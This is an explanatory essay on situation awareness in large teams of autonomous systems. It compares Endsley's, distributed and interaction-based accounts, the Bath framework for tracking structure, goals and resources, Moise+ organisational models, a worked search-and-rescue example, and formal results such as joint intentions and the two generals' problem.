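# Situation awareness of group structure, goals and resources in large teams of autonomous systems

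## What situation awareness means for one agent and for a team

Situation awareness means noticing what matters in one's surroundings, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The idea comes from research on people in demanding jobs, especially pilots and air traffic controllers. Stanton, Salmon and Walker report in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* that the phrase rarely appeared in English-language print before the late 1980s, when the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and others began to publish on it. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, sport, process control and the emergency services, and more recently to teams where some or all of the members are machines.

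Situation awareness for a machine working alone means knowing the terrain, weather and obstacles around it. A machine in a team also needs to know which agent directs it, which agents it directs, what they are all trying to achieve, and how much fuel, money or computing time they have left. A camera shows little of this information, so the machine gets it mostly through messages. The information goes out of date, and in a team of hundreds there is far too much of it for any one member to follow.

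### Agents, teams and sub-groups

An autonomous agent is a system that carries out tasks without direct human control, such as a drone, a wheeled robot or a software program. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) defines "intelligent autonomous systems" in nearly the same way and adds that they often recognise patterns and learn.

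In a common definition, which Eduardo Salas and colleagues wrote for people in 1995, a team is two or more members who depend on one another, work toward a common goal, hold assigned roles and stay together for a limited time. Humr and colleagues allow any of the members to be machines. Neither definition limits a team's size, but a thousand members cannot all work closely with one another, so large teams split into sub-groups. An agent's sub-group is the part of the team in which it does its daily work. Its manager directs its work, it directs the work of its subordinates, and it exchanges information with its contacts, which are agents in other sub-groups.

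In an invented example, a search-and-rescue team of 1,111 vehicles goes into a region after an earthquake. One lead vehicle directs 10 managers, each manager directs 10 sub-managers, and each of the 100 sub-managers directs 10 field vehicles. The 1,000 field vehicles do the searching. Each field vehicle works directly with the others in its sub-group, which are its sub-manager and nine other field vehicles. Those ten are a little under one per cent of the other 1,110 vehicles in the team. The lead vehicle also deals directly with only ten others.

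### Endsley's three levels, applied to teammates

Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Her work started in aviation, where the elements include altitude and other aircraft. The same levels apply to teammates with little adjustment.

Take one sub-manager and its ten field vehicles:

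- **Perceiving.** The latest report from field vehicle 7 is four minutes old and gives its battery as 18 per cent.
- **Understanding.** Vehicle 7 cannot both finish its strip of ground and get back to a charging point, and it is the only one of the ten with a thermal camera.
- **Projecting.** In a quarter of an hour part of the strip will lie unsearched, and the sub-manager will have to ask its own manager for the loan of a thermal camera from elsewhere.

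Each level depends on the one below, so errors at a lower level affect those above it. If the report on vehicle 7 is forty minutes old and nothing marks it as old, the sub-manager can reason correctly and still produce a wrong plan. An agent's local view is all the information it currently holds about its team. This view is always partial, and in this case the sub-manager cannot tell from its own information that the view is also out of date.

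### Three accounts of awareness in a team

Researchers have long disputed how to extend the concept of situation awareness from one agent to a team. In Endsley's own extension, which is the simplest, a team has good awareness to the degree that every member has the awareness its own responsibilities require. Members have to agree only where their requirements overlap, and Endsley and Jones reserve the term "shared" awareness for that overlap. For example, a field vehicle and its sub-manager both need to know the boundaries of the vehicle's search strip, but only the sub-manager needs to know the battery levels of all ten vehicles.

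An advantage of this account is that researchers can test it by asking questions. In Endsley's method, the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks everyone what is happening. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, did this with 17 people, most of them serving military personnel, who were training to run rescues of missing or captured personnel. The trainees worked in four separate rooms, one each for the army, the navy, special operations and a joint team meant to oversee everything. Over five scenarios, the researchers stopped the exercise 15 times and asked seven questions, including how many incidents the trainee knew of, who was coordinating each one, what state the people in trouble were in, and what further assets a rescue would need.

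No trainee gave a completely correct set of answers at any stop. Of 255 possible sets (17 trainees, 15 stops), 247 were partly right. The researchers also corrected for imagined incidents, so a trainee who reported four when there were three had the rest of the score cut by a third. After that correction, the average score was 0.21 out of 1. These were small teams of adults with years of service, and each scenario had at most twelve incidents. Such teams therefore cannot depend on each member knowing everything the questions covered. But the result is weaker evidence against Endsley's account than it looks, because everyone got the same seven questions whatever their role, and her account doesn't require people in the navy room to know about the army's work.

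Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues studied situation awareness in the whole system rather than in each member. They built on Edwin Hutchins, whose studies of ship navigation teams treated fixing a ship's position as one computation spread over several people and their instruments. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the idea with a fire crew. A handheld gas analyser registers that fumes have passed a threshold. The fire-fighter carrying it reads the meter, judges the level dangerous and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander sees the pause and orders the crew out. The crew gets out even though no person or device has all the information and the commander never sees a gas reading. On this account, members' views are compatible but not identical, and making them identical may do harm because every extra exchange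 takes time and attention.

Their human-team study took place at a Royal Navy training school, in simulators of a frigate's operations room. Observers plugged into officers' consoles to listen to radio traffic during air, surface and submarine threats, and the researchers interviewed an expert about the decisions involved. From the interview they extracted 64 "knowledge objects", such as threat, range and intent, and mapped the links between them. Twelve objects had five or more links. The phase of work determined which of these twelve mattered. Intelligence mattered only in planning, while intent mattered in five of the seven phases. Identifying targets involved five of the twelve, and engaging them involved ten. Most of the information passed through two officers.

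The map is a useful description of what an operations room has to know, and later analysts could copy the procedure for a machine team. But it is weak evidence for the theory. The network of 64 objects does not refer to job roles, so it cannot show that the officers' individual views were compatible, and the study did not compare well-informed crews with badly informed ones. Stanton and colleagues speculate that workload and uncertainty rise with the number of objects a crew has to manage, but say this needs testing.

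The frigate paper also makes a suggestion that matters more for large teams than the map does. Besides awareness of its own task, each member needs some awareness of who is likely to know what, so that it knows where to look for information. The researchers call this "meta-SA" and suggest that it may be the truest description of distributed awareness. In the rescue team, a field vehicle with no information about spare batteries can manage if it can reach an agent that has it, but if it doesn't know which agent that is, it has to ask at random.

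Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and Jennifer Winner (2006) defined team awareness as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions", rather than as something located in the members or in the system's stock of knowledge. They considered military command settings with dozens, hundreds or even thousands of participants, and asked whether it is necessary or sufficient for each individual to be independently aware of a change. In their account, team awareness exists while members interact and has to be measured during that interaction, by watching how the team detects and handles a change, without pausing to question its members.

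The rescue exercise gave some support to this view, although it used Endsley's method. Saner and colleagues found that workload, years of service, earlier experience of such rescues and membership of the joint team all failed to predict how much an individual knew. They had more success predicting how much of the picture two people shared. Pairs shared more if both people had done this kind of work before and, against the researchers' expectation, if they sat further from the joint team that was meant to be the hub. The researchers guess that news moved directly among the service rooms, often without going through the hub. They read the pattern as favouring Gorman, Cooke and Winner, because coordination among members mattered more than what any member brought to the exercise.

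That reading relies heavily on a small study. Seventeen people make 136 pairs, but each person appears in 16 of them, so the pairs are not independent and the statistics look stronger than they are. In the first scenario, the relation to the hub was reversed. The similarity formula compares how much two people got right on a question, regardless of which incidents they got right, so two trainees who were each correct about a different half of the incidents would be scored as perfectly alike. The study still offers a modest warning to anyone designing a hierarchy, because being at the centre did not give people a better picture of the situation in this exercise. In the team of 1,111, the lead vehicle and its ten managers would need some way to get that picture.

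### What happens when one member lacks a fact

The accounts differ most clearly when an agent lacks relevant information. Suppose field vehicle 7 is about to recharge at a neighbouring sub-group's charging point, but its local view doesn't show that the point has just run out of spare batteries.

On Endsley's account, the team's awareness is already defective, because vehicle 7 is heading there and needs the fact for its job. The predicted result is a wasted trip. Hundreds of field vehicles in other districts lack the same fact, but this does no harm because their jobs don't require it.

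Stanton and Salmon's group would expect no harm as long as some agent, or a shared record such as a database, holds the fact and passes it on before vehicle 7 sets out. One of their founding propositions is that one agent can make up for another's poor awareness. They predict trouble when no route connects the two. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) concludes that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. For the wasted trip, that would mean repairing the message routes rather than changing vehicle 7.

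Gorman, Cooke and Winner judge a team's situation awareness by what the team does next. Vehicle 7 announces its destination, its contact there turns it away, and the sub-manager sends it somewhere else. If this happens promptly, the team was aware in their sense, even if vehicle 7 never stores any information about batteries. On this view, a team in which every vehicle stores that information but none reacts to it should still fail.

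Critics complain that Endsley treats team awareness as the sum of individual awareness, which is how *Is situation awareness all in the mind* describes the psychological approach. Stanton and Salmon's group add that two members can receive identical information and interpret it differently. Stanton and colleagues' review gives the example of an instruction from air traffic control, which the pilot who is flying and the pilot who is monitoring each interpret in light of their own job. Endsley replies in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that such criticisms misread her model. She seems largely right on this point, since her definition of team awareness already lets members know different things and requires the same knowledge only where two roles need the same item. She can answer the interaction account with her 1995 distinction between awareness as a state of knowledge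 and the processes by which people reach it. Gorman, Cooke and Winner would answer that in a fast-changing situation the state is out of date by the time anyone has measured it.

She also objects, more fundamentally, that data in a report, a display or an electronic system are not awareness, because inanimate objects are not aware of anything. Taken strictly, that would rule out the gas analyser and all 1,111 vehicles. Stanton and colleagues say an artefact has awareness at least in the sense that it holds information relevant to the context. This weaker, functional sense is the workable one for teams of machines, with the added requirement that the agent can act on the information it holds. Whether a vehicle has subjective experience makes no difference to whether it arrives at an empty charging point.

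Humr and colleagues doubt that machines working with people can achieve even a functional version of situation awareness. They argue that intelligent autonomous systems cannot generate shared awareness with humans, partly because such systems cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise. Their argument is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment. The premise about reasoning is hard to maintain for current language-model agents (programs in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages), which routinely compare alternatives. The argument also concerns teams of humans and machines, so it does not address how well machines can keep track of one another.

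Stanton, Salmon and Walker conclude their review by saying that the right model depends on the problem, which is a reasonable answer for a large machine team. A designer has to start from Endsley's account, because a vehicle's software needs a definite list of the information to hold, and only her account supplies one for each role. But such a list easily leaves out who knows what, which the frigate researchers thought so important, and a team can have everything on the list and still fail to react when something changes.

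### Kinds of evidence

Research on machine teams uses several kinds of evidence, which address different parts of the problem. In requirements analysis, researchers work out from the job what each member must know, but they cannot tell from this how much a missing item harms the team's work. Formal proofs can establish that some kinds of awareness are impossible for any team that meets their assumptions. Simulations let researchers run hundreds of agents under controlled conditions, but the simulated radios and sensors fail only in the ways someone programmed. Field trials with robots expose teams to real failures, usually with far fewer machines. In controlled experiments with language-model agents, researchers can change one thing, such as who holds which fact, and see how it affects the result. Reports from runs with about a thousand agents come closest to the size of the rescue team,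 though a single run without a comparison can show that a problem occurred but seldom what caused it.

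## What each agent must track: structure, goals and resources

In *A Framework to Manage the Complex Organization of Collaborating* (2010), Johnson, Hourizi and two colleagues at the University of Bath set out what autonomous systems would need to collaborate in large groups, including what each machine should know. A research centre established by the UK Ministry of Defence funded some of the work. One hope was that a single person could look after many vehicles at once, which is hardly possible if that person has to settle every clash between them.

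They used requirements analysis. Starting from earlier research on small groups, they considered what changes as a group grows and listed the extra capabilities a machine would then need. They ran no experiment, so the resulting specification is based on reasoning from that research.

In a small group, they say, each member can often follow the goals, tasks, resources and abilities of every other member, which they call "1:1 understanding". By a small group they mean five or fewer members working in the same place on clearly defined tasks, though they did not measure five as a threshold. They add that smooth collaboration is difficult even in a group this small. In a large group, a member may understand some of the others in this way, but not all of them. Each member of a team of five has four others to follow, while each vehicle in the rescue team of 1,111 has 1,110.

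A member of a large team needs a coarser understanding of the rest of the team. A sub-manager might record that a neighbouring district is two-thirds searched but hold no information about the 111 vehicles searching it.

Johnson and colleagues divide what a group has to manage into four structures:

- the task structure, meaning the goals, the sub-goals they break into and the actions that achieve them;
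- the organisational structure, meaning the pattern of relationships inside the group and in the organisations around it, such as the armed forces of several allies;
- the group structure, meaning who belongs to the group and in what role;
- the resource structure, meaning who holds what and where more can come from.

A change in structure, goals or resources usually forces changes in the other two. The framework includes awareness because an agent can resolve only the conflicts it has noticed. The researchers use "conflict" broadly, to cover cases such as two vehicles heading for one charger or two opinions about who is in charge. Good planning avoids some conflicts, but others arise once conditions change.

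### The three lists

To track structure, an agent must be able to identify its local managers, subordinates and contacts, and must know how to communicate with each of them. For example, a vehicle behind a ridge may be reachable only through a relay, and a sub-manager that has the vehicle's name but not the relay's cannot direct it. The agent must also notice when a change of roles gives it a new manager, subordinate or contact.

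Johnson and colleagues list the agent's own objectives and, "depending on their role", those of managers, subordinates and contacts. They do not work out which role needs which goals, and this is the vaguest part of their analysis. They say the amount of detail needed varies with trust. A manager that trusts a sub-group needs only its agreement to reach a sub-goal, perhaps by a certain time. A manager with little trust may demand a full description of how the sub-group will do it, which gives both sides more information to send and keep up to date.

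An agent must also track its own actions and how they affect the goals of the agents it deals with. A field vehicle that stops in a narrow street to save power may serve its own goal while blocking the vehicle behind it. Agents in key roles are responsible for tracking more distant effects, and an effective group structure is supposed to give them the understanding they need.

Each agent must track resources at three levels: its own reserve, the amount it can obtain within its sub-group, and the kind and amount it can obtain from a central store. The researchers count knowledge as a resource, along with fuel and payload, so an agent whose radio link fails loses a resource as well as a means of communication.

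Later researchers have drawn up similar lists. Du, Thudumu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Context-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, count task objectives, organisational structure, roles and time as context that an agent uses. Their list covers structure and goals but not resources. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) includes resource status and the availability of agents, but assigns them to the state of the whole system rather than the local state of any one agent. That leaves open how much of the system's state each agent should receive, which is the question all three lists address.

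### What an agent cannot know and what it need not know

Johnson and colleagues write that no comprehensive awareness of all the group's goals "either can or must be maintained by a single actor". The claim that no single actor can maintain this awareness needs different support from the claim that no single actor has to.

A machine can easily store every agent's goal, since 1,111 vehicles with a hundred-byte goal each would need only about 111 kilobytes. Any real limit on holding all the goals must lie in keeping them current or working out what they imply together. The Bath researchers assume there is such a limit, and elsewhere mention "the impossibility of monitoring every actor, action and objective" as if it were generally accepted. Establishing the limit would require proofs or at least estimates of the work involved, and they give neither.

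The claim that an agent *need not* hold all the goals is about how the team has divided its work. It could be true even if radio and computing time were unlimited, and it could be false for some jobs. Suppose all 1,000 field vehicles had to cross one single-lane bridge. Each crossing would affect every other vehicle, so some agent would need a view of the whole queue. If no agent could have that view, the team would be in trouble however well each vehicle kept its own three lists. Large teams therefore depend much more on the "need not" claim than on the "cannot" claim, and the "need not" claim holds only while the team's structure suits the task.

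One structure the researchers suggest divides the work into parts and lets outsiders deal with each part only through a middle manager, or gatekeeper. They acknowledge that the group may lack awareness and that the gatekeeper may become a bottleneck. In the rescue team, suppose each of a manager's ten sub-managers sends it one request a minute, and the manager needs ten seconds to deal with each. It can handle six a minute, so the backlog grows by four a minute. After 15 minutes, 60 requests are waiting and a new one will wait ten minutes for an answer, by which time a report of a low battery may be useless.

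### Homogeneous and heterogeneous groups

How hard a group's structure is to track depends on whether all participants understand it the same way. Johnson and colleagues call a group homogeneous if it has a single structure that every participant understands identically. In a heterogeneous group, participants may disagree about which roles exist, what each involves and who assigns them.

This usage is unusual. In robotics "heterogeneous" usually refers to hardware, as in *Active Exploitation of Redundancies in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Systems* (2021), though Du and colleagues use it to describe behaviour. In the Bath sense, a mix of drones and trucks under one agreed chain of command is homogeneous, while a thousand identical drones from two armies that disagree about who commands are heterogeneous.

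The researchers say that awareness of structure is easy in a homogeneous group because the members have an identical understanding by definition. But a working team has to send messages to achieve the identical understanding that the definition assumes. If a manager fails and half its sub-managers hear who has replaced it before the others do, the group is heterogeneous until the others hear too. Even when the structure is permanent and agreed, each agent must find out who currently fills the posts around it.

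In a homogeneous, structured group, how a departure affects an agent depends on the departing agent's place in the group. If a vehicle breaks down on the other side of the region, a field vehicle need not change anything. If the vehicle was in the same sub-group, the remaining members may have to divide its area among themselves. If it was the agent's manager, subordinate or contact, the agent has to deal with a replacement, and its own role and goals may change as a result. The same applies to arrivals.

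### Writing the lists into an agent

Software needs these lists in a form it can check and update. Researchers on multi-agent systems have developed organisational models for this, including the well-known Moise+. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) explains Moise+ using a football team as an example.

Its structural part consists of roles, groups and links between roles. An acquaintance link lets agents in one role keep a representation of agents in another, so it governs what a local view may contain. A communication link also lets them send messages to those agents, and an authority link allows all of this and giving orders as well. Each group has a minimum and maximum number of agents for each role.

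Links run one way, which matters in a hierarchy. In the football example the coach has authority over the players, but the players have only an acquaintance link to the coach. The coach may instruct them, and they have no right to send a message back. A rescue team on that pattern would fail the first time a sub-manager had to ask for a thermal camera, so its designer needs a link in each direction:

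- link(manager, sub-manager, authority)
- link(sub-manager, manager, communication)

The functional part of Moise+ is a tree of goals. A goal splits into sub-goals that agents pursue in sequence, in parallel, or as alternatives. Searching a block, for example, splits into searching ten strips in parallel, and each strip splits into sweeping the ground and then reporting. Goals are grouped into missions, and an agent that commits to a mission takes on all its goals. The tree also determines when an agent can start on a goal. In the football example, a midfielder committed to an attack tries to get the ball only after it has reached midfield.

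Permissions and obligations connect roles to missions. The expression obl(sub-manager, search-block, Any) means that whoever plays the sub-manager role ought to commit to the block search at any time. Because the obligation belongs to the role, it passes to a replacement without anyone rewriting it.

Moise+ fits the Bath lists well for structure and goals, with one gap. It links roles rather than individuals, so a communication link between sub-managers that holds across groups would let each of the 100 message the other 99. Limiting each to two contacts requires extra groups, with links that hold only inside them. Moise+ has nothing for resources. *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) formally sets out the later version of the model, which still has structural, functional and normative parts but none for reserves, so a designer has to keep those elsewhere.

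*Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes a record that agents can reason with. The record lists which roles depend on others to complete an objective and which obligations agents have violated. OMACS, a model by Scott DeLoach and colleagues, adds each agent's capabilities, so that software can calculate how well an agent would fill a role.

Some agent also has to keep the official record of the organisation's state. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2005), in *S-Moise+*, describe software in which one agent, the OrgManager, stores the current state of the whole organisation. When another agent asks for a copy, it receives only the part that its acquaintance links permit. This gives each agent a limited local view, but having to go through the OrgManager can delay agents. Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, programmed two teams for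 a version of the video game Bomberman, one with Moise+ and one without. In the Moise+ team, an exploring agent that had reached its goal reported to the central agent and waited for another, while the explorer in the other team picked a new spot and moved on at once. Jensen also found the Moise+ code clearer, because the goals and their order were in one specification. The comparison covers only two programs for one game, so it does not show how large the delay would be elsewhere.

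Designers of teams of language-model agents now face the same choice between written rules and loose description. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) criticises defining roles by descriptive prompts instead of executable contracts, and blames this for agents that appear to have abilities they lack. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes an extreme form of strict rules, in which each agent receives only its own role's slice of the state and can neither see other agents' slices nor receive messages from them. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) takes the opposite side and argues that fixed roles copy a human limitation, since a language-model agent can switch from one job to another without penalty. Even if switching is that easy for the agent itself, the other agents still have to find out what it is doing now, so frequent role changes make the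 structure list harder to keep.

### The record of one sub-manager

The rescue team's managers are numbered 1 to 10 and its sub-managers 1 to 100, so that manager 4 directs sub-managers 31 to 40. Sub-manager 37 directs ten field vehicles, including vehicle 7, which has the thermal camera. The middle column of the table below shows sub-manager 37's record at 14:00, arranged by the three lists. The right-hand column shows it at 14:20, after the team lost manager 4.

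| Entry | At 14:00 | At 14:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Own role | Sub-manager of block 37 | Unchanged |
| Manager | Manager 4, by long-range radio | The former sub-manager 38, by long-range radio |
| Subordinates | Field vehicles 1 to 10, by short-range radio | Unchanged |
| Contacts | Sub-manager 38 (also under manager 4); sub-manager 41 (under manager 5) | The new sub-manager of block 38; sub-manager 41 |
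| Own goal | Search block 37 by 17:00 | Unchanged; new manager has confirmed it |
| Manager's goal | Search the ten blocks of district 4 by 19:00 | Unchanged |
| Subordinates' goals | One strip each | Unchanged |
| Contacts' goals | Block 38: start on the shared boundary at 15:00. Block 41: keep the depot road clear | Block 38 now starts at 15:30 |
| Effect of own actions | If vehicle 7 finishes its strip late, block 38 starts late | Same, with half an hour more to spare |
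| Own battery | 64 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Sub-group's reserve | 3 spare batteries at the charging point | 3 |
| Central reserve | 40 spare batteries at the depot, as of 13:30 | 40, still as of 13:30 |

The record names 13 other vehicles, a little over one per cent of the 1,110. It does not name the lead vehicle, whose purposes reach sub-manager 37 only through manager 4's goal. The depot entry includes the time of the count, which the Bath lists do not require. A full version would need a time for every entry.

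Manager 4 normally reports every two minutes. Its last report arrives at 14:06, and at 14:12, after three missed reports, sub-manager 37 marks it as silent. Sub-manager 37 shouldn't delete manager 4's entry yet, because the fault may be in its own radio. One of its contacts, sub-manager 38, has received nothing from manager 4 either, so the fault is probably at the manager's end. Another contact, sub-manager 41, works under manager 5 and can pass this information up to the lead vehicle.

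Johnson and colleagues warn that losing a superior or a contact can cut an agent off from everything outside its sub-group. Sub-manager 37 avoids this only because one of its contacts serves under a different manager. It still loses access to the 40 batteries at the depot, because requests for them go through manager 4, who has yet to be replaced. Until then, the entry for the central reserve should list 40 batteries in stock and none available to sub-manager 37.

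At 14:20 the lead vehicle makes sub-manager 38 the new manager, and one of the field vehicles in block 38 takes over as sub-manager. Sub-manager 37's former contact is now its manager, so it needs a new contact in block 38. It also has to check that its own goal still stands. The structure lists of its ten field vehicles stay the same. The change directly involves 21 vehicles (the lead vehicle, the ten sub-managers of district 4 and the ten field vehicles of block 38), plus some contacts. The other 98 per cent or so can carry on, which is the practical benefit of short lists, provided that the news reaches all 21.

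An organisational model would handle some of this automatically. If a district group must contain one manager, a district without one is no longer "well formed" in Hübner's specification, and software can detect the gap. The 2005 software handles sudden loss less well because its rules suit an orderly exit. An agent may give up a role only after its missions have ended, and may leave the organisation only once it has no roles or missions. A wrecked vehicle sends no request to leave, so the OrgManager would keep listing it as manager until something else intervened. The team still has to find a successor. Moise+ uses a special group of agents that reorganises the rest, while OMACS has policies for one agent to replace another.

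### Ten vehicles and three spare batteries

Late in the afternoon, all ten field vehicles in block 37 run low on charge. Each vehicle's local view correctly lists three spare batteries at the charging point, so each concludes that there are enough and sets off to take one. Three vehicles get a battery, and the other seven make the trip for nothing. If the trip uses five per cent of each vehicle's charge, the seven waste 35 percentage points in total. The order of arrival decides which vehicles get a battery, so vehicle 7, which has the only thermal camera, may well not get one.

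Every vehicle was right about the reserve, but none had a claim on it that the other nine would respect. The vehicles need a rule that picks three of them to go, because more awareness wouldn't necessarily help. If each vehicle also learned that the other nine were low, all ten might still go, or all ten might hold back and leave the batteries on the rack.

One such rule is to let the sub-manager decide. It can send vehicle 7 first and then the two with the least charge, at the price of ten more requests through a gatekeeper. Another is to keep claims in a shared record next to the stock. The figure that a vehicle should plan with is then

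available = stock − outstanding claims

After three claims, three batteries are still in stock but none are available, so the other seven vehicles can look elsewhere before they use any charge. The record has to check availability and enter the claim in a single step. Otherwise, two vehicles can both read that one battery is available and both claim it. Claims also need an expiry time, or a vehicle that breaks down on the way will keep its battery from everyone else.

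Moise+ can express a rule of this kind even though it has no part for resources. The designer defines a mission called "take a spare battery" and limits it to three agents. In Hübner's specification, a commitment beyond the maximum fails by default, so the fourth vehicle learns at once that it has no claim to a battery. Because the limit applies to commitments rather than batteries, the designer must make sure that a vehicle still counts towards the limit after it has driven off with a battery.

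The same problem occurs at each level. A hundred sub-managers can each have a correct count of 40 batteries at the depot, but if each relies on getting one, 60 will go without. Agents that share a budget of money or computing time can make the same mistake, and they may use up the budget before anyone notices a queue. Johnson and colleagues' framework covers conflicts over resources and ways to resolve them. But their list of what an agent should track includes the amounts it can obtain and omits what other agents have already claimed, so a designer who followed only the list would build agents with the same problem as the ten vehicles just described.

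### Requirements without a test

The battery example shows a general weakness of requirements analysis. A missing item goes unnoticed until someone thinks of a case where it matters. The method also doesn't weight the items. If a radio can carry only half of sub-manager 37's record, the lists don't show whether the goals of its contacts matter more than the stock at the depot. They also don't show how old an entry can be before it does more harm than good.

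Most items on the lists are hard to dispute. An agent clearly can't take instructions if it doesn't know who directs it. The omissions are riskier, because a designer who adopts the lists assumes that sub-manager 37 can do its job with no entries for 1,097 of the other vehicles. Whether it can depends on the task, the radios and how often things change. Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), who design agents to run telecommunications networks in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to judge the overall trustworthiness of an autonomous system.

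The Bath researchers knew this and called their requirements candidates. They planned to build simulated autonomous systems that met them, and also left heterogeneous groups for later. The same four people presented the framework again that July at a conference in Freiburg, but their abstract, *A framework for managing collaboration and conflict in complex systems* (Carrigan, Forbes and colleagues, 2010), mentions no simulation or test, and none seems to have appeared since. The university's publication record lists two citations for the paper by Johnson and colleagues, so few others are likely to have tested the requirements. A direct test would give a simulated team the full record, remove one entry at a time from every vehicle, and measure how much ground goes unsearched.

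## Why no agent can hold the whole picture: formal results

Johnson and colleagues assumed that no single actor can follow everything in a large group. Computer scientists have proved several results that bear on this assumption, though none proves it outright. The best known concerns what two agents can agree on over an unreliable radio, so it applies even to the smallest team. The limits that tighten as a team grows come mostly from simple arithmetic about message counts, reading time and delay.

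### Joint intentions

Theories of teamwork start from what members must believe about one another. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate without being a team. In the convoy that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) analyze in *On Acting Together*, driver A leads and driver B follows until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this.

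The arrangement can still fail. If A realises that it doesn't know where B lives, nothing in the agreement stops it from speeding off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. If B only suspects that A would misread such a stop, B may keep driving a faulty car.

The proposed remedy is a joint commitment. Two agents have jointly committed to a goal if three conditions hold:

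- They mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal.
- They mutually believe that both of them want to reach it.
- They mutually believe that each of them holds it as a "weak goal". This lasts until they mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that they never can, or that their reason for pursuing it has gone.

An agent has a weak goal if it still wants to reach the goal, or if it believes the goal is already achieved or impossible and wants both agents to mutually believe this. A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action together while sharing this state of mind.

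The weak goal is there because the agents' beliefs can diverge. Each can be sure only that the other is either still pursuing the goal or trying to report that there is no longer any point. Levesque and colleagues prove that an agent that privately discovers the goal has been achieved or is impossible drops it, but commits to making the discovery mutually believed. Suppose field vehicles 7 and 8 have jointly committed to clearing a doorway, and vehicle 7 finds that the room behind it has collapsed. Vehicle 7 may stop digging, but it can't leave without telling vehicle 8 about the collapse.

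The definition covers only two agents. If all 1,111 vehicles made one joint commitment to the search, any vehicle that learned the search had become impossible would have to get the other 1,110 to believe it, to believe that everyone else believed it, and so on. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief.

### SharedPlans

In the theory of SharedPlans, members can know much less about one another's work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, use "recipe" for a set of actions that together amount to doing some larger action, along with constraints such as a deadline. A group has a full SharedPlan if:

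- the members mutually believe that each of them intends the group to succeed;
- they mutually believe in the same top-level recipe;
- for each action in that recipe, some member or sub-group has its own full plan, or the group has contracted the action out;
- the whole group mutually believes that whoever is to do an action has a workable recipe for it, and that the other members intend them to be able to carry it out.

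A group that has worked out only part of its plan still has a SharedPlan if it has a full plan for completing the rest.

What lets members lack the details is the position of the words "there is a recipe" in the definition. For the sub-group doing an action, the condition is:

there is a recipe R such that the sub-group has a full plan using R

For the group as a whole, it is:

the group mutually believes that there is some recipe R which the sub-group can carry out and has a full plan to use

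The sub-group needs a particular recipe, while everyone else only needs to believe that one exists. In the rescue team, the top-level recipe could be ten district searches. A vehicle in district 4 would need to believe that district 5 had a workable way to search its ground, but not to know which of district 5's hundred field vehicles took which strip. Grosz and Kraus note that even when a group's plan is complete, there may be no member who knows all of it.

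This freedom has a drawback, which they illustrate with two people making dinner. Kate, who is making the appetiser, plans to use all the mushrooms for mushroom puffs, not knowing that Dan needs mushrooms for his lasagne. Each intends the other to succeed, so neither would knowingly spoil the other's dish, but neither knows that their plans conflict.

To be sure of detecting every such conflict, each cook would have to work out all the ways the other might proceed, or the two would have to keep exchanging the full details of their plans. Grosz and Kraus reject both as impractical, because an agent that avoided every possible conflict would have few options left, and full exchange would take an enormous amount of communication. They suggest that in some domains recipes should list the resources that members might compete for. For block 37, that list would include the three spare batteries.

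SharedPlans therefore remove most of the detail from each member's local view but still require mutual belief. Every member of the rescue team would have to believe in the ten-district recipe, believe that everyone else believed in it, and so on without end.

### Two generals and one messenger

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, asked whether a group can reach such a state by exchanging messages. By their definition, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with what the agent has observed. Everyone in a group may know a fact, everyone may know that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge if this holds at every level. Common knowledge has the same endless structure as mutual belief, but unlike a mutual belief, it must be true.

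The computer scientist Jim Gray described the standard example in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or captured.

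Suppose every journey succeeds:

1. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". When it arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows.
2. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. A now knows that B knows, but B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement. B now knows that A knows that B knows, and this time A is the one left in doubt.

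Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but the sender of the last one is always unsure whether it arrived. A short proof shows that no exchange of messages avoids this. Suppose a procedure guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all. Of all the cases in which they attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message was delivered in that case, because the generals have no plan to attack without any. The sender of the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived, so that general would also have attacked if the messenger had been captured. By the guarantee, the other general would then have attacked too. But that attack would have involved one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest case. So under any procedure with this guarantee, the generals never attack.

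Halpern and Moses prove the general result behind the story. If messages may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages at all. The proof assumes that all later messages could always go missing, and that an agent that hears nothing must allow that none of its own messages arrived. A fact that designers build into every agent before the start can still be common knowledge. And if all agents read the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

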